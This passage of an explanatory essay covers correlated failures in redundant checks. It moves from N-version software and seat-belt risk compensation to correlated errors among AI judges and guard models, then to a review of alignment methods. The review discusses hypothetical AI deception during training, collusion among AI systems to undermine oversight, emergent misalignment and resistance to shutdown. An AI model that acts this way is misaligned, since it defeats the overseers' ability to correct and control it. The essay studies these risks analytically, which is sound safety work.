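Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and that each program fails on an easy input with probability 5% and on a hard one with probability 55%. The average failure rate is 10%. Two programs both fail on 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of inputs, compared with 1% if failures were independent. The variance of the failure probability across inputs is 0.0225, and dividing it by 0.1 × 0.9 gives a failure correlation of 0.25. Failures are correlated because once one program has failed, the chance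 that the input is hard rises from 10% to 55%, so the other program fails with probability 32.5% instead of 10%.

A later study of the faults in the 27 programs, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), fits this account. It found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors seemed unrelated but still produced correlated failures, because certain special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson doubted that minor changes in working conditions would do much to reduce correlated failures.

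Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Inputs that are hard under method A may be easy under method B, so each method gets its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the example, suppose that method B also has a hard tenth of inputs, on which it fails 55% of the time.

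| Inputs that are hard for method B | Both programs fail | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same tenth as for A | 3.25% | 0.25 |
| A tenth that overlaps A's only by chance | 1.00% | 0 |
| A tenth that never overlaps A's | 0.75% | −0.03 |

If the two methods have the same average and variance, their covariance cannot exceed that variance, so mixing them is never worse than using one of them twice. But if the second method is less reliable, the loss in reliability can outweigh the benefit of diversity.

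Negative correlation has also turned up in real programs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. Researchers later switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than they would have if the faults were independent, and others far less often. In the strongly negative pairs, one program could fail only by wrongly outputting 1 and the other only by wrongly outputting 0, so they never failed on the same input.

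### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three former students argued that the experiment had measured a casual class project rather than their method. They said that the programs were too small, the testing too light and the rules for keeping programmers apart too loose, and that their own experiments had found few identical faults.

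In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs with an average failure rate of 0.07% were not careless work. The UCLA study that their critics cited most had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test this and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent. Knight and Leveson added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left programmers little to do differently. Experience did not clearly prevent correlated failures either, since the failures of one participant with more than ten years of professional programming correlated with those of a student who had none.

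Later evidence supports Knight and Leveson's conclusion that nobody may assume independently written programs fail independently, which was all they set out to test. It also gives their critics some support on how much correlation to expect. Bishop noted that the missile task combines many conditions with a logical OR, which hides an error in one condition whenever another is true. Errors in different programs therefore become visible on the same inputs, even if they arose independently. For this reason, he thought the task might be something of a worst case.

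Stricter development also helped. In a later flight-control experiment, voting among three programs cut failures about thirteenfold after one round of acceptance tests, compared with fourfold in the NASA study. After a second round, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults.

Testing may remove unshared faults more readily than shared ones, which improves the programs but leaves a larger proportion of faults with a common source. In a German reactor experiment that Bishop reviewed, flaws in the common specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

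### The same specification, forty years later

AI coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, have made extra versions easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million random inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

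Most of the failures came from the same geometry mistake. Two conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, that circle is too large, because a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter already contains all three points. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

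The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', averaging 387 failures per million tests instead of 700. But trios of the agents' programs that decided by majority vote still failed 131 times on average, compared with about 40 for trios of the students' programs. More than half of the individual failures came from one bad program, which the other two programs in a trio could usually outvote, but voting didn't help when two of the three shared the circle mistake. About two-thirds of all possible trios never failed, and nearly all the rest failed on 419 inputs.

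The experiment used one specification and one program per configuration, so another task might give different results. The specification has also been public for decades, and the models may have learned from the same discussions of it. Even so, changing the model, the agent and the language did not produce a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

### AI models that check one another

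Developers use language models to grade answers, supply training signals and monitor other models. A guard model from another company looks like an independently written program, and several studies have measured how independent such models are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. For a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

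Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their index measures how much more often two models agree than two independent models of the same accuracy would, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. It is 0 for independent models and at most 1. Across 130 models, the index rose with accuracy even between models from different developers, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

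Similarity also distorts grading, because a judge that shares another model's misconception marks the wrong answer as right. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 with accuracy held constant.

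More recent models are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between the small models' errors and those of six leading models was 0.07.

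Choosing the least correlated pair on these grounds alone would be a mistake. The estimates below come from putting the averages for all six leading models and the five small ones into the formula for two filters. The last column matters if a person has to review every disagreement.

| Pair of judges | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two small models | 16% | 36% |
| Two leading models | 5.5% | 11% |
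| One of each | 4.8% | 35% |

The small models are the least useful pair despite their low correlation, because they are wrong so often. Pairing a leading model with a small model works slightly better than pairing it with a second leading model, even though the small model errs three times as often. But the gain is less than one percentage point, and using the small model triples the number of cases that go to review, which is a heavy safety tax.

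Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reached a similar conclusion from direct measurements on 15 open-weight models. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. When they used one type of probe to read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly. Joint acceptance was lower for probes than for the models' written answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated.

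### What a vote is worth

A panel of n equally correlated judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. As the panel grows, this number approaches a limit of 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

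On a second set of items, the panel's majority was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar loss for 15 models, whose majority vote scored 84.3% while the best model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually picked the same wrong option.

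These panels are cases of conflict, since adding judges made the result worse than the best judge alone. Two filters on a fixed stream of requests cannot conflict if either one can block a request. Under a majority vote, no judge can block a request alone, so weaker judges with a shared misconception can overrule a better one. A developer could instead let any single monitor raise an alarm, which would catch more harm but also cause more false refusals.

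Faulty answer keys could make models look more alike than they are, because every model that gives the right answer to a mislabeled question appears to make the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates, where different models' errors correlated at 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items, and removing them barely changed the shared error.

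Kohli also tested whether the models failed together on items that people find hard. Sorting items by how much the 100 people disagreed explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in the main test, and no more than about a third in any test with finer sorting. This suggests that models and people find different things hard, which is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee because their θ is the difficulty for whoever does the building or checking. A human reviewer may therefore be a more useful partner for a model than a second model, though Kohli did not test such pairs.

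Even accurate pairwise correlations can underestimate how often every member of a larger group fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen cases give only a rough estimate, but the excess suggests that all the models fail on some problems for a common reason that pairwise figures don't capture. No vote or other rule for choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those problems. A developer who wants to know how often all checkers fail should therefore count such cases directly.

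That count requires cases with known answers, which are scarce where oversight matters most. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute that needs no labels. They give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this must share an error. For written answers, after adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. In most of the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from two correct verdicts without an answer key.

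## Car safety rules, second inspectors and how people respond to protection

A computer program makes the same mistakes whether or not a second program runs beside it, but people may act less carefully when they know that something protects them. They may create more dangerous situations, which is called risk compensation, or catch fewer errors when they share a checking job. Economists have studied risk compensation mostly on the roads, where millions of people use the same few safety devices and governments count the deaths.

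### Speed as something drivers buy

In the 1960s, US regulators began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that these rules had not lowered the death rate on the roads, because drivers took more risks when a crash was less dangerous for them.

The argument treats driving as a choice problem, which Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, write in terms of expected utility. In simplified form, a driver gets value V(s) from speed s, crashes with probability p(s) and loses L in a crash. The driver picks s to maximize

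V(s) − p(s)·L.

At the driver's best speed, the value of going slightly faster equals the extra expected loss, so V′(s) = p′(s)·L. A seat belt lowers the loss L, so the value of going slightly faster now exceeds the extra expected loss, and the driver speeds up until the two are equal again. Speed here stands for anything risky that saves time or gives pleasure, such as following the next car closely.

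How much drivers speed up depends on how quickly the value of extra speed falls. Suppose a belt halves L and the probability of a crash rises with the square of speed. If V′(s) is proportional to 1/s, the driver goes 41% faster, crashes twice as often and faces the same risk as before. If V′(s) is proportional to 1/s³, the driver goes 19% faster and crashes 41% more often. The table applies both cases to 100 units of harm, 88 to people in cars and 12 to people outside them, which is roughly how US road deaths divide. It assumes that harm to people outside cars rises in proportion to crashes.

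| | Harm inside cars | Harm outside cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belt | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Belt, same speed | 44 | 12 | 56 |
| Belt, 19% faster | 62 | 17 | 79 |
| Belt, 41% faster | 88 | 24 | 112 |

A speed limit set at the speed drivers already choose without belts averts nothing by itself. In the third row, the belt averts 21 units alone and the full 44 with the limit, so the two are complements.

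Peltzman's own estimates lie between the last two rows. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes his analysis of US accident data from 1947 to 1972. He projected pre-regulation death rates forward, allowing for income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend. Actual deaths after regulation were no lower than projected. Pedestrians made up a larger share of the dead, and accidents that only damaged property became more common.

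Peltzman's theory allows an offset of any size, and he found a complete one in his data. The psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts a complete offset. It holds that people compare the risk they feel with a target level they are willing to accept, and adjust their behavior until the two match. Under this theory, safer cars and roads bring no lasting benefit, and only measures that change the target, such as rewards for drivers who avoid crashes, can help.

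Wilde's best-known example is Sweden's switch from left-hand to right-hand traffic in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their old level within about a year as drivers got used to the change. The episode shows that drivers respond to how dangerous a road feels. But if a population held its accident rate at a target, the rate would not have fallen, so Wilde's theory fits the episode only if drivers misjudged the danger for a year. Wilde never explained how to measure the target, which makes the theory hard to test.

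### Deaths after seat belt laws

Peltzman's statistics did not hold up well. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his time-series equations and found them too unstable for prediction, which his conclusion partly relied on. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated the same model with richer data and found little or no offset. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would tell an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He stood by the theory and noted that his critics dispute only the size of the response.

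Seat belt laws allow a better test. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belted drivers take more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, looked for this effect in all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly all of them adopted belt laws in that period, but in different years.

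Comparing states directly is misleading because people buckle up more where roads are dangerous. Higher belt use therefore goes with more deaths inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav controlled for permanent differences between states and used only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. They found that each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, with no significant change in deaths outside cars.

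A statistically insignificant result does not rule out some compensation. In the linear version of Cohen and Einav's model, the central estimate implies that additional deaths outside cars offset 13% of the lives saved inside them, and the upper end of the 95% range implies about 40%. In the logarithmic version, the central estimate is a slight fall in deaths outside cars, but the upper end implies that additional deaths offset about a fifth of the lives saved.

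They also left one result unexplained. In a logarithmic regression on the laws themselves, deaths outside cars were about 9% higher in states whose seat belt laws let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt from the time the laws began. The increase disappeared in the linear version.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. In the added years, 21 states began letting police stop drivers for a seatbelt violation alone. These stronger laws cut deaths in cars by 5–9%. Most estimates for people outside cars showed no effect. But of the four estimates that gave populous states more weight, three showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from a weaker law to a stronger one.

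Older studies that report an offset also imply a modest one. Vrolix describes work by Evans and Graham on US states from 1975 to 1987, in which seat belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%. In states with weaker enforcement, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. About 35,000 people a year died in cars and 5,000 outside them. Even if all deaths outside cars had risen by 14.3%, about 700 more people a year would have died outside cars and 2,800 fewer in them.

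Winston and colleagues reached a different conclusion about airbags and antilock brakes. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. About 270 of them switched to a car with an airbag, and a similar number switched to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy these devices, but neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers had given up the added safety to drive faster. The evidence on injuries is weak, however. The sample contained 614 accidents that only damaged property and just 32 more serious ones, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

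The same team has since become more critical of the field, and in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that most studies cannot measure compensation. Closed-track tests remove the danger that drivers would respond to, and police records omit every crash that a device or a careful driver prevented. Statewide totals avoid both problems, but they can answer only the few questions for which laws happened to change at suitable times. This is a reason to give the studies of belt laws more weight than the others.

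Riskier driving by people who wear seat belts probably cancels well under half of the belts' benefit and may cancel none of it. Where it does occur, the harm falls on people outside the car.

Drivers take more risks in response to devices that help them avoid a crash, such as antilock brakes and studded tires, than to devices that protect them in one, probably because they can feel the difference in braking every day. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines an extreme case, Formula One, and estimates that changes that made the cars safer between 1963 and 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties.

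### Hedlund's conditions and AI users

In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation likely. People must notice the safeguard, it must affect them, they must have a motive to change their behavior, and they must be free to change it. He offered these as rules of thumb for roads and other physical dangers, but they also apply fairly well to a programmer using an AI coding agent when a second model checks the agent's work before a green tick appears.

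Users can see the tick, refusals and requests for approval. They can't tell from an ordinary session whether the developer filtered the training data or uses probes, so those measures can't make them less careful unless the developer advertises them.

The tick also makes it less likely that a bug gets through and that the programmer is blamed for it. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents may be just as visible, but it doesn't change the risks for someone who would never ask about them.

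People who check an AI's work less do so to save time. Reading code that an agent has written is slow, and an employer may judge programmers by how many tasks they finish. Someone who asks a chatbot for a film recommendation saves almost no time by checking less.

Control, or how freely people can change their own behavior, varies most. A freelancer can stop reading the code altogether, or let the agent run without asking for approval. A pharmacist has less freedom if the hospital requires them to sign every prescription drafted by AI, although they could still sign without reading it.

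The green tick meets all four conditions and the nerve agent filter meets at most one or two, so compensation should be much stronger for the tick. If the programmer reads less, most of the harm from any extra bugs falls on the customers who run the software, just as the harm from faster driving falls on pedestrians. AI companies may respond similarly to their own safeguards when they decide what to release.

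### Who works when two people guard the same thing

The programmer and the checking model both look for the same bugs. When two people share such a job, each can leave the work to the other. In Varian's city walls example, safety depended on the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). In his third case, total effort, it depends on the sum of the efforts.

Suppose that a system fails with probability e^(−F), where F is the sum, the smaller or the larger of two people's efforts. The total-effort case, where F is the sum, describes two independent checkers, because e^(−(x₁+x₂)) is the product of their miss rates, e^(−x₁) and e^(−x₂). Suppose also that a failure costs an engineer 20 and a manager 50, and that each unit of effort costs either of them 1. A person working alone who would lose v from a failure minimizes v·e^(−x) + x, so they stop when the probability of failure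 reaches 1/v. Working alone, the engineer would accept a 5% risk, which takes 3.0 units of effort, and the manager a 2% risk, which takes 3.9.

In the total-effort case, suppose the engineer starts with 3.0 units. The manager wants a lower risk and adds 0.9. The risk is now 2%, so the engineer can save effort by cutting back, and the manager makes up the difference. This continues until the manager does all the work.

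In the weakest-link case, at best the two engineers do 3.0 units each, which is as much as the less motivated one will do, and the risk is 5%. They can also get stuck at any lower level, including zero, because neither gains by doing more than the other.

In the best-shot case, only one person works, and Varian says it will be the one with the most to gain relative to the cost. With these numbers, though, it is also stable for the engineer to work alone. If the engineer has already done 3.0 units, the manager would have to spend 3.9 to replace that work with something better, and the fall in risk from 5% to 2% is worth only 1.5 to the manager.

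| How efforts combine | Who works | Risk of failure | Risk that is best for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The manager | 2% | 1.4% |
| Weakest link | Both equally | 5% or more | 2.9% |
| Best shot | Either one | 2% or 5% | 1.4% |

The last column shows the risk that would minimize the two people's combined costs. The risk is higher than this in every case because each person ignores the other's losses. When safety depends on total effort, Varian recommends making the person who can do the work most cheaply liable for the other's losses too. When it depends on the weakest link, he recommends a required standard of care, with liability only for those who fall below it.

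The order of work also matters. Suppose, in the total-effort case, that one person goes first and the other can see what has been done. If the manager goes first, the manager does nothing, because the engineer will then bring the risk down to 5%. That leaves the manager with an expected loss of 2.5, compared with a total cost of 4.9 for doing the job. If the engineer goes first, the engineer does nothing and the manager brings the risk down to 2%. Varian therefore advises letting the person with the lower ratio of benefit to cost go first. In a chain of reviews, the last check should go to whoever has the most at stake relative to the cost of checking.

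### When a second inspector makes things worse

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, studied teams whose members are all alike. Each of n inspectors independently looks for the same error, and if all of them miss it, each pays a penalty B. Let e be the probability that there is an error, q each inspector's miss rate and c(q) the cost of the effort that achieves it. An inspector stops improving when the expected penalty avoided by a further reduction in q equals its cost:

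e·qⁿ⁻¹·B = −c′(q).

Adding an inspector lowers the left side, because the others will probably catch the error anyway. Each inspector therefore works less hard and q rises. The probability that all of them miss, qⁿ, can rise or fall. Cheng shows that the direction depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the effort needed for further improvement falls when q rises by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, inspectors slack only a little before further slacking stops being worthwhile, so an extra inspector makes the team more reliable. If it is below 1, they slack so much that the team becomes less reliable.

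The table works out three cases. In each, an inspector who works alone misses 1% of errors.

| Elasticity | All miss, one inspector | All miss, two | All miss, three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 4.6% | 6.3% |

If nobody slacked, two inspectors would together miss 0.01% of errors. Even in the most favorable row, they miss about twenty times as many. In the middle row, which has the same form of effort as the example of the engineer and the manager, the second inspector makes no difference. Varian likewise found that adding identical people leaves the outcome unchanged. In the bottom row, each inspector misses more than a fifth of the errors, and the pair is in conflict because one inspector alone would miss fewer.

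Cheng considers only the outcome in which everyone behaves alike. The bottom row has another outcome, in which the first inspector carries on as before and the second does nothing. The team then still misses 1%, so the second inspector's salary is wasted.

Cheng's model supports the political scientist Scott Sagan's 2004 argument that redundancy, such as extra nuclear security forces, can make a system less reliable. If two forces guard the same plant, each may rely on the other to watch a quiet gate. Even if no one reduces their effort, each additional guard is one more person a thief could bribe.

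A person who reviews an AI system's output after a guard model has screened it faces a similar choice. Only the reviewer can become less careful, and they have less reason to read carefully because the guard model leaves fewer errors to find. Suppose the guard model misses 10% of errors and the reviewer would miss 1% without it. If the reviewer stayed as careful as before, and the reviewer and guard model missed errors independently, 0.1% of errors would get past both. In Cheng's model, a reviewer with an elasticity of 2 becomes less careful and misses 3.2% of the errors that remain, so 0.32% get past both. At an elasticity of 1, the reviewer's loss of care cancels the benefit of the guard model, and 1% of errors still get through. At 0.5, the reviewer stops reading altogether, and 10% get through, ten times as many as without the guard model.

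These figures are for a reviewer who weighs only effort against a penalty, but many people also take pride in their work. A company can test how its own reviewers behave by planting known errors in the material and telling a random half of the reviewers that a guard model has already screened it. Any difference in the share of planted errors each group catches is the effect of knowing about the other check.

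Planted errors can also remove the incentive to slack. In Cheng's model, inspectors face a penalty only when the whole team fails, so each has less reason to be careful as the others improve. If the company instead scores each reviewer on the planted errors they catch, and inserts those errors after the guard model has run, the reward for careful reading no longer depends on how good the guard model is.

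## Seven alignment methods and the conditions under which each fails

A company can plant errors to test how well a reviewer and a guard model work together, but no one can run such a test on AI systems that do not exist yet, which are the ones that worry many safety researchers most. Dung and Mai therefore used argument instead of experiment to compare alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make a model pursue the goals they intend. They asked whether each of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance that each of seven methods fails. They released the analysis in October 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

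### The methods and the conditions

Three of the methods adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from large amounts of text. With human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. AI feedback replaces or supplements the human raters with a second model that applies written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

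Researchers designed debate and iterated amplification to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that a human judge picks as the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems to solve. Developers then train the systems to match what the person and the systems achieved together, and repeat the process with the stronger systems.

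In representation engineering, researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that are associated with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a model that would explain observations and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, but pursue no goals.

Dung and Mai consider seven conditions that might defeat these methods:

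- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax.
- AI capabilities jump suddenly or pass a level that the method cannot handle.
- Models become deceptive early in training and pretend to share their developers' goals.
- AI systems collude to undermine a method that relies on some of them to train or control others.
- Emergent misalignment occurs, which means that training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways.
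- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalize dangerously from alignment training, for instance by behaving well only in situations that resemble it.

The table below follows the published version. A cross means the condition threatens the method, a dash means it does not, and a question mark means Dung and Mai were unsure. Daggers mark entries that conflict with Dung and Mai's own text.

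| Method | Unpaid safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging no easier | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong training | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | –† | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗† |
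| Scientist AI | ✗ | ?† | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | –† | –† | – | – | ✗ |

Human feedback fails when a model is so capable that raters cannot tell whether its statements are true. Debate should work for longer, but not indefinitely, since gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format. Dung and Mai argue that debate resists deception because formal results show honest debaters winning, though these results rest on idealized assumptions. Representation engineering is applied after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that is already deceptive might evade it. Training against the internal signs of deception could also teach a model to deceive better.

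Dung and Mai's table conflicts with their text on five points, in both the preprint and the published version. In the table, neither deception nor collusion threatens iterated amplification, but in the text they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They mark it as unclear in the table whether capability jumps would make Scientist AI fail, but call them a failure mode in the text. In the table and in their discussion of the method, they give representation engineering a low safety tax and treat it as vulnerable to dangerous generalization, but in their conclusions they give it a moderate safety tax and say it is not vulnerable.

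These conflicts affect the ranking. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure conditions. In the table, Scientist AI has one and iterated amplification has two, but representation engineering also has two and costs much less. The reasons they give in discussing each method imply two conditions for Scientist AI, the same number as for representation engineering, and four for iterated amplification.

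### Why the cheap methods fail together

Human feedback and AI feedback share five failure conditions and differ only on collusion, because human feedback involves no second AI system for a model to collude with. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same failure conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalization.

The three feedback methods take little extra work because developers can add them to the usual process, in which a model learns first from text, then from worked examples, then from feedback. They fail together because, by the time feedback begins, the model may already have learned to deceive, and it keeps whatever it learned from the text, including the "evil" personas that researchers have linked to emergent misalignment. Feedback steers the model through judgments of its outputs, which works only if the outputs are easier to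 judge than to produce.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid several of these conditions by replacing the usual process, which also makes them expensive. Representation engineering, by contrast, fits the usual process and costs little, but it relies on the model's internal activity instead of ratings.

Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the three feedback methods carries high risk. They would often prioritize research on a method that fails differently from the others over one that fails less often. They prefer Scientist AI to iterated amplification because it needs no human labeling and has no obvious limit on performance. They also want research on adding both debate and representation engineering to the usual process. Developers could keep some methods in reserve and switch to them if, for example, models start to resist being shut down.

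The methods that fail differently are also the hardest to combine. The feedback methods and representation engineering are easy to combine. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its goals in the same process, and Scientist AI requires a new kind of training.

### From shared conditions to joint failures

A developer cannot work out how often two methods would fail together just by counting the conditions they share. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has a 10% chance of holding, independently of the others, and that a method fails whenever at least one of the conditions marked with a cross for it holds. Human feedback has five crosses, so its probability of failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. All five conditions also defeat AI feedback, so if a developer adds AI feedback, the probability that both fail is still 41%.

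Debate and representation engineering fail together if models generalize dangerously. They also fail together if early deception defeats representation engineering while one of debate's other four conditions defeats debate. The probability is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 13%.

| Methods combined | Conditions they share | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and AI feedback | 5 | 41% |
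| Human feedback and representation engineering | 2 | 19% |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 | 13% |
| Human feedback and Scientist AI | 0 | 4% |

Two methods with no condition in common can still fail together, because different conditions can hold at the same time. The results are also sensitive to single entries. If capability jumps make Scientist AI fail, as Dung and Mai say in their text, the figure in the last row rises from 4% to 13%.

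The conditions are also not equally likely, and Dung and Mai do not assign them probabilities. If dangerous generalization had a probability of 40%, any combination of methods without Scientist AI, such as debate and representation engineering, would fail together at least 40% of the time.

In this calculation, representation engineering alone fails 19% of the time, and adding human feedback doesn't lower that rate. That is hard to believe, since developers rely on human feedback to make a model follow instructions. The crosses show which conditions could make a method fail, but not how much harm the method prevents when it works.

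Dung and Mai call the entries in their table exploratory and uncertain. Researchers can measure failure correlation directly for safeguards around an existing model, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, but not for a sudden leap in capabilities that has not happened. The table is therefore most useful for finding pairs of methods that obviously share weaknesses, and much less useful for ranking the rest.

### When nobody pays the safety tax

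A safety tax that developers won't accept keeps them from using a method at all, whereas the other six conditions make a method work badly. Dung and Mai give the example of a rule that limits companies to building AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would break the rule because stronger systems are so valuable.

If developers become less willing to pay for safety, they will stop using both Scientist AI and iterated amplification. That leaves mostly the cheap methods, which share nearly all of their other failure conditions. Competition between companies could therefore first eliminate the methods whose failure conditions differ most from the rest.

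The safety tax also limits how many methods a developer can combine. Suppose a developer will give up at most 10% of a model's performance, and three methods each reduce it by 4%. The developer could use any two, but all three would reduce performance by 12%. Under every other condition, adding a method can only lower the chance that all of them fail, but the safety tax means that adding one can push the total loss past what the developer will accept. Whether a developer will accept a method therefore depends on which others it has already adopted, and a separate mark for each method cannot show this.

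Dung and Mai recommend political action to make developers more willing and able to pay for alignment, and publicly funded projects that do not have to keep up with competitors. Canada's government has moved in this direction by supporting LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched to build Scientist AI (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). The lab had reportedly raised an initial US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation.

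Public money can pay for developing a method, but companies still have to use it. They might find Scientist AI easier to adopt if it checked the actions of their existing models instead of replacing them, a role that LawZero and Dung and Mai both envisage. A company would then keep its own model's performance and pay only for the check.

### A formal argument for Scientist AI

Dung and Mai doubted that Scientist AI would stay safe at high capability, partly because a sufficiently capable system might develop goals even if nobody gave it any. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this worry with a mathematical argument.

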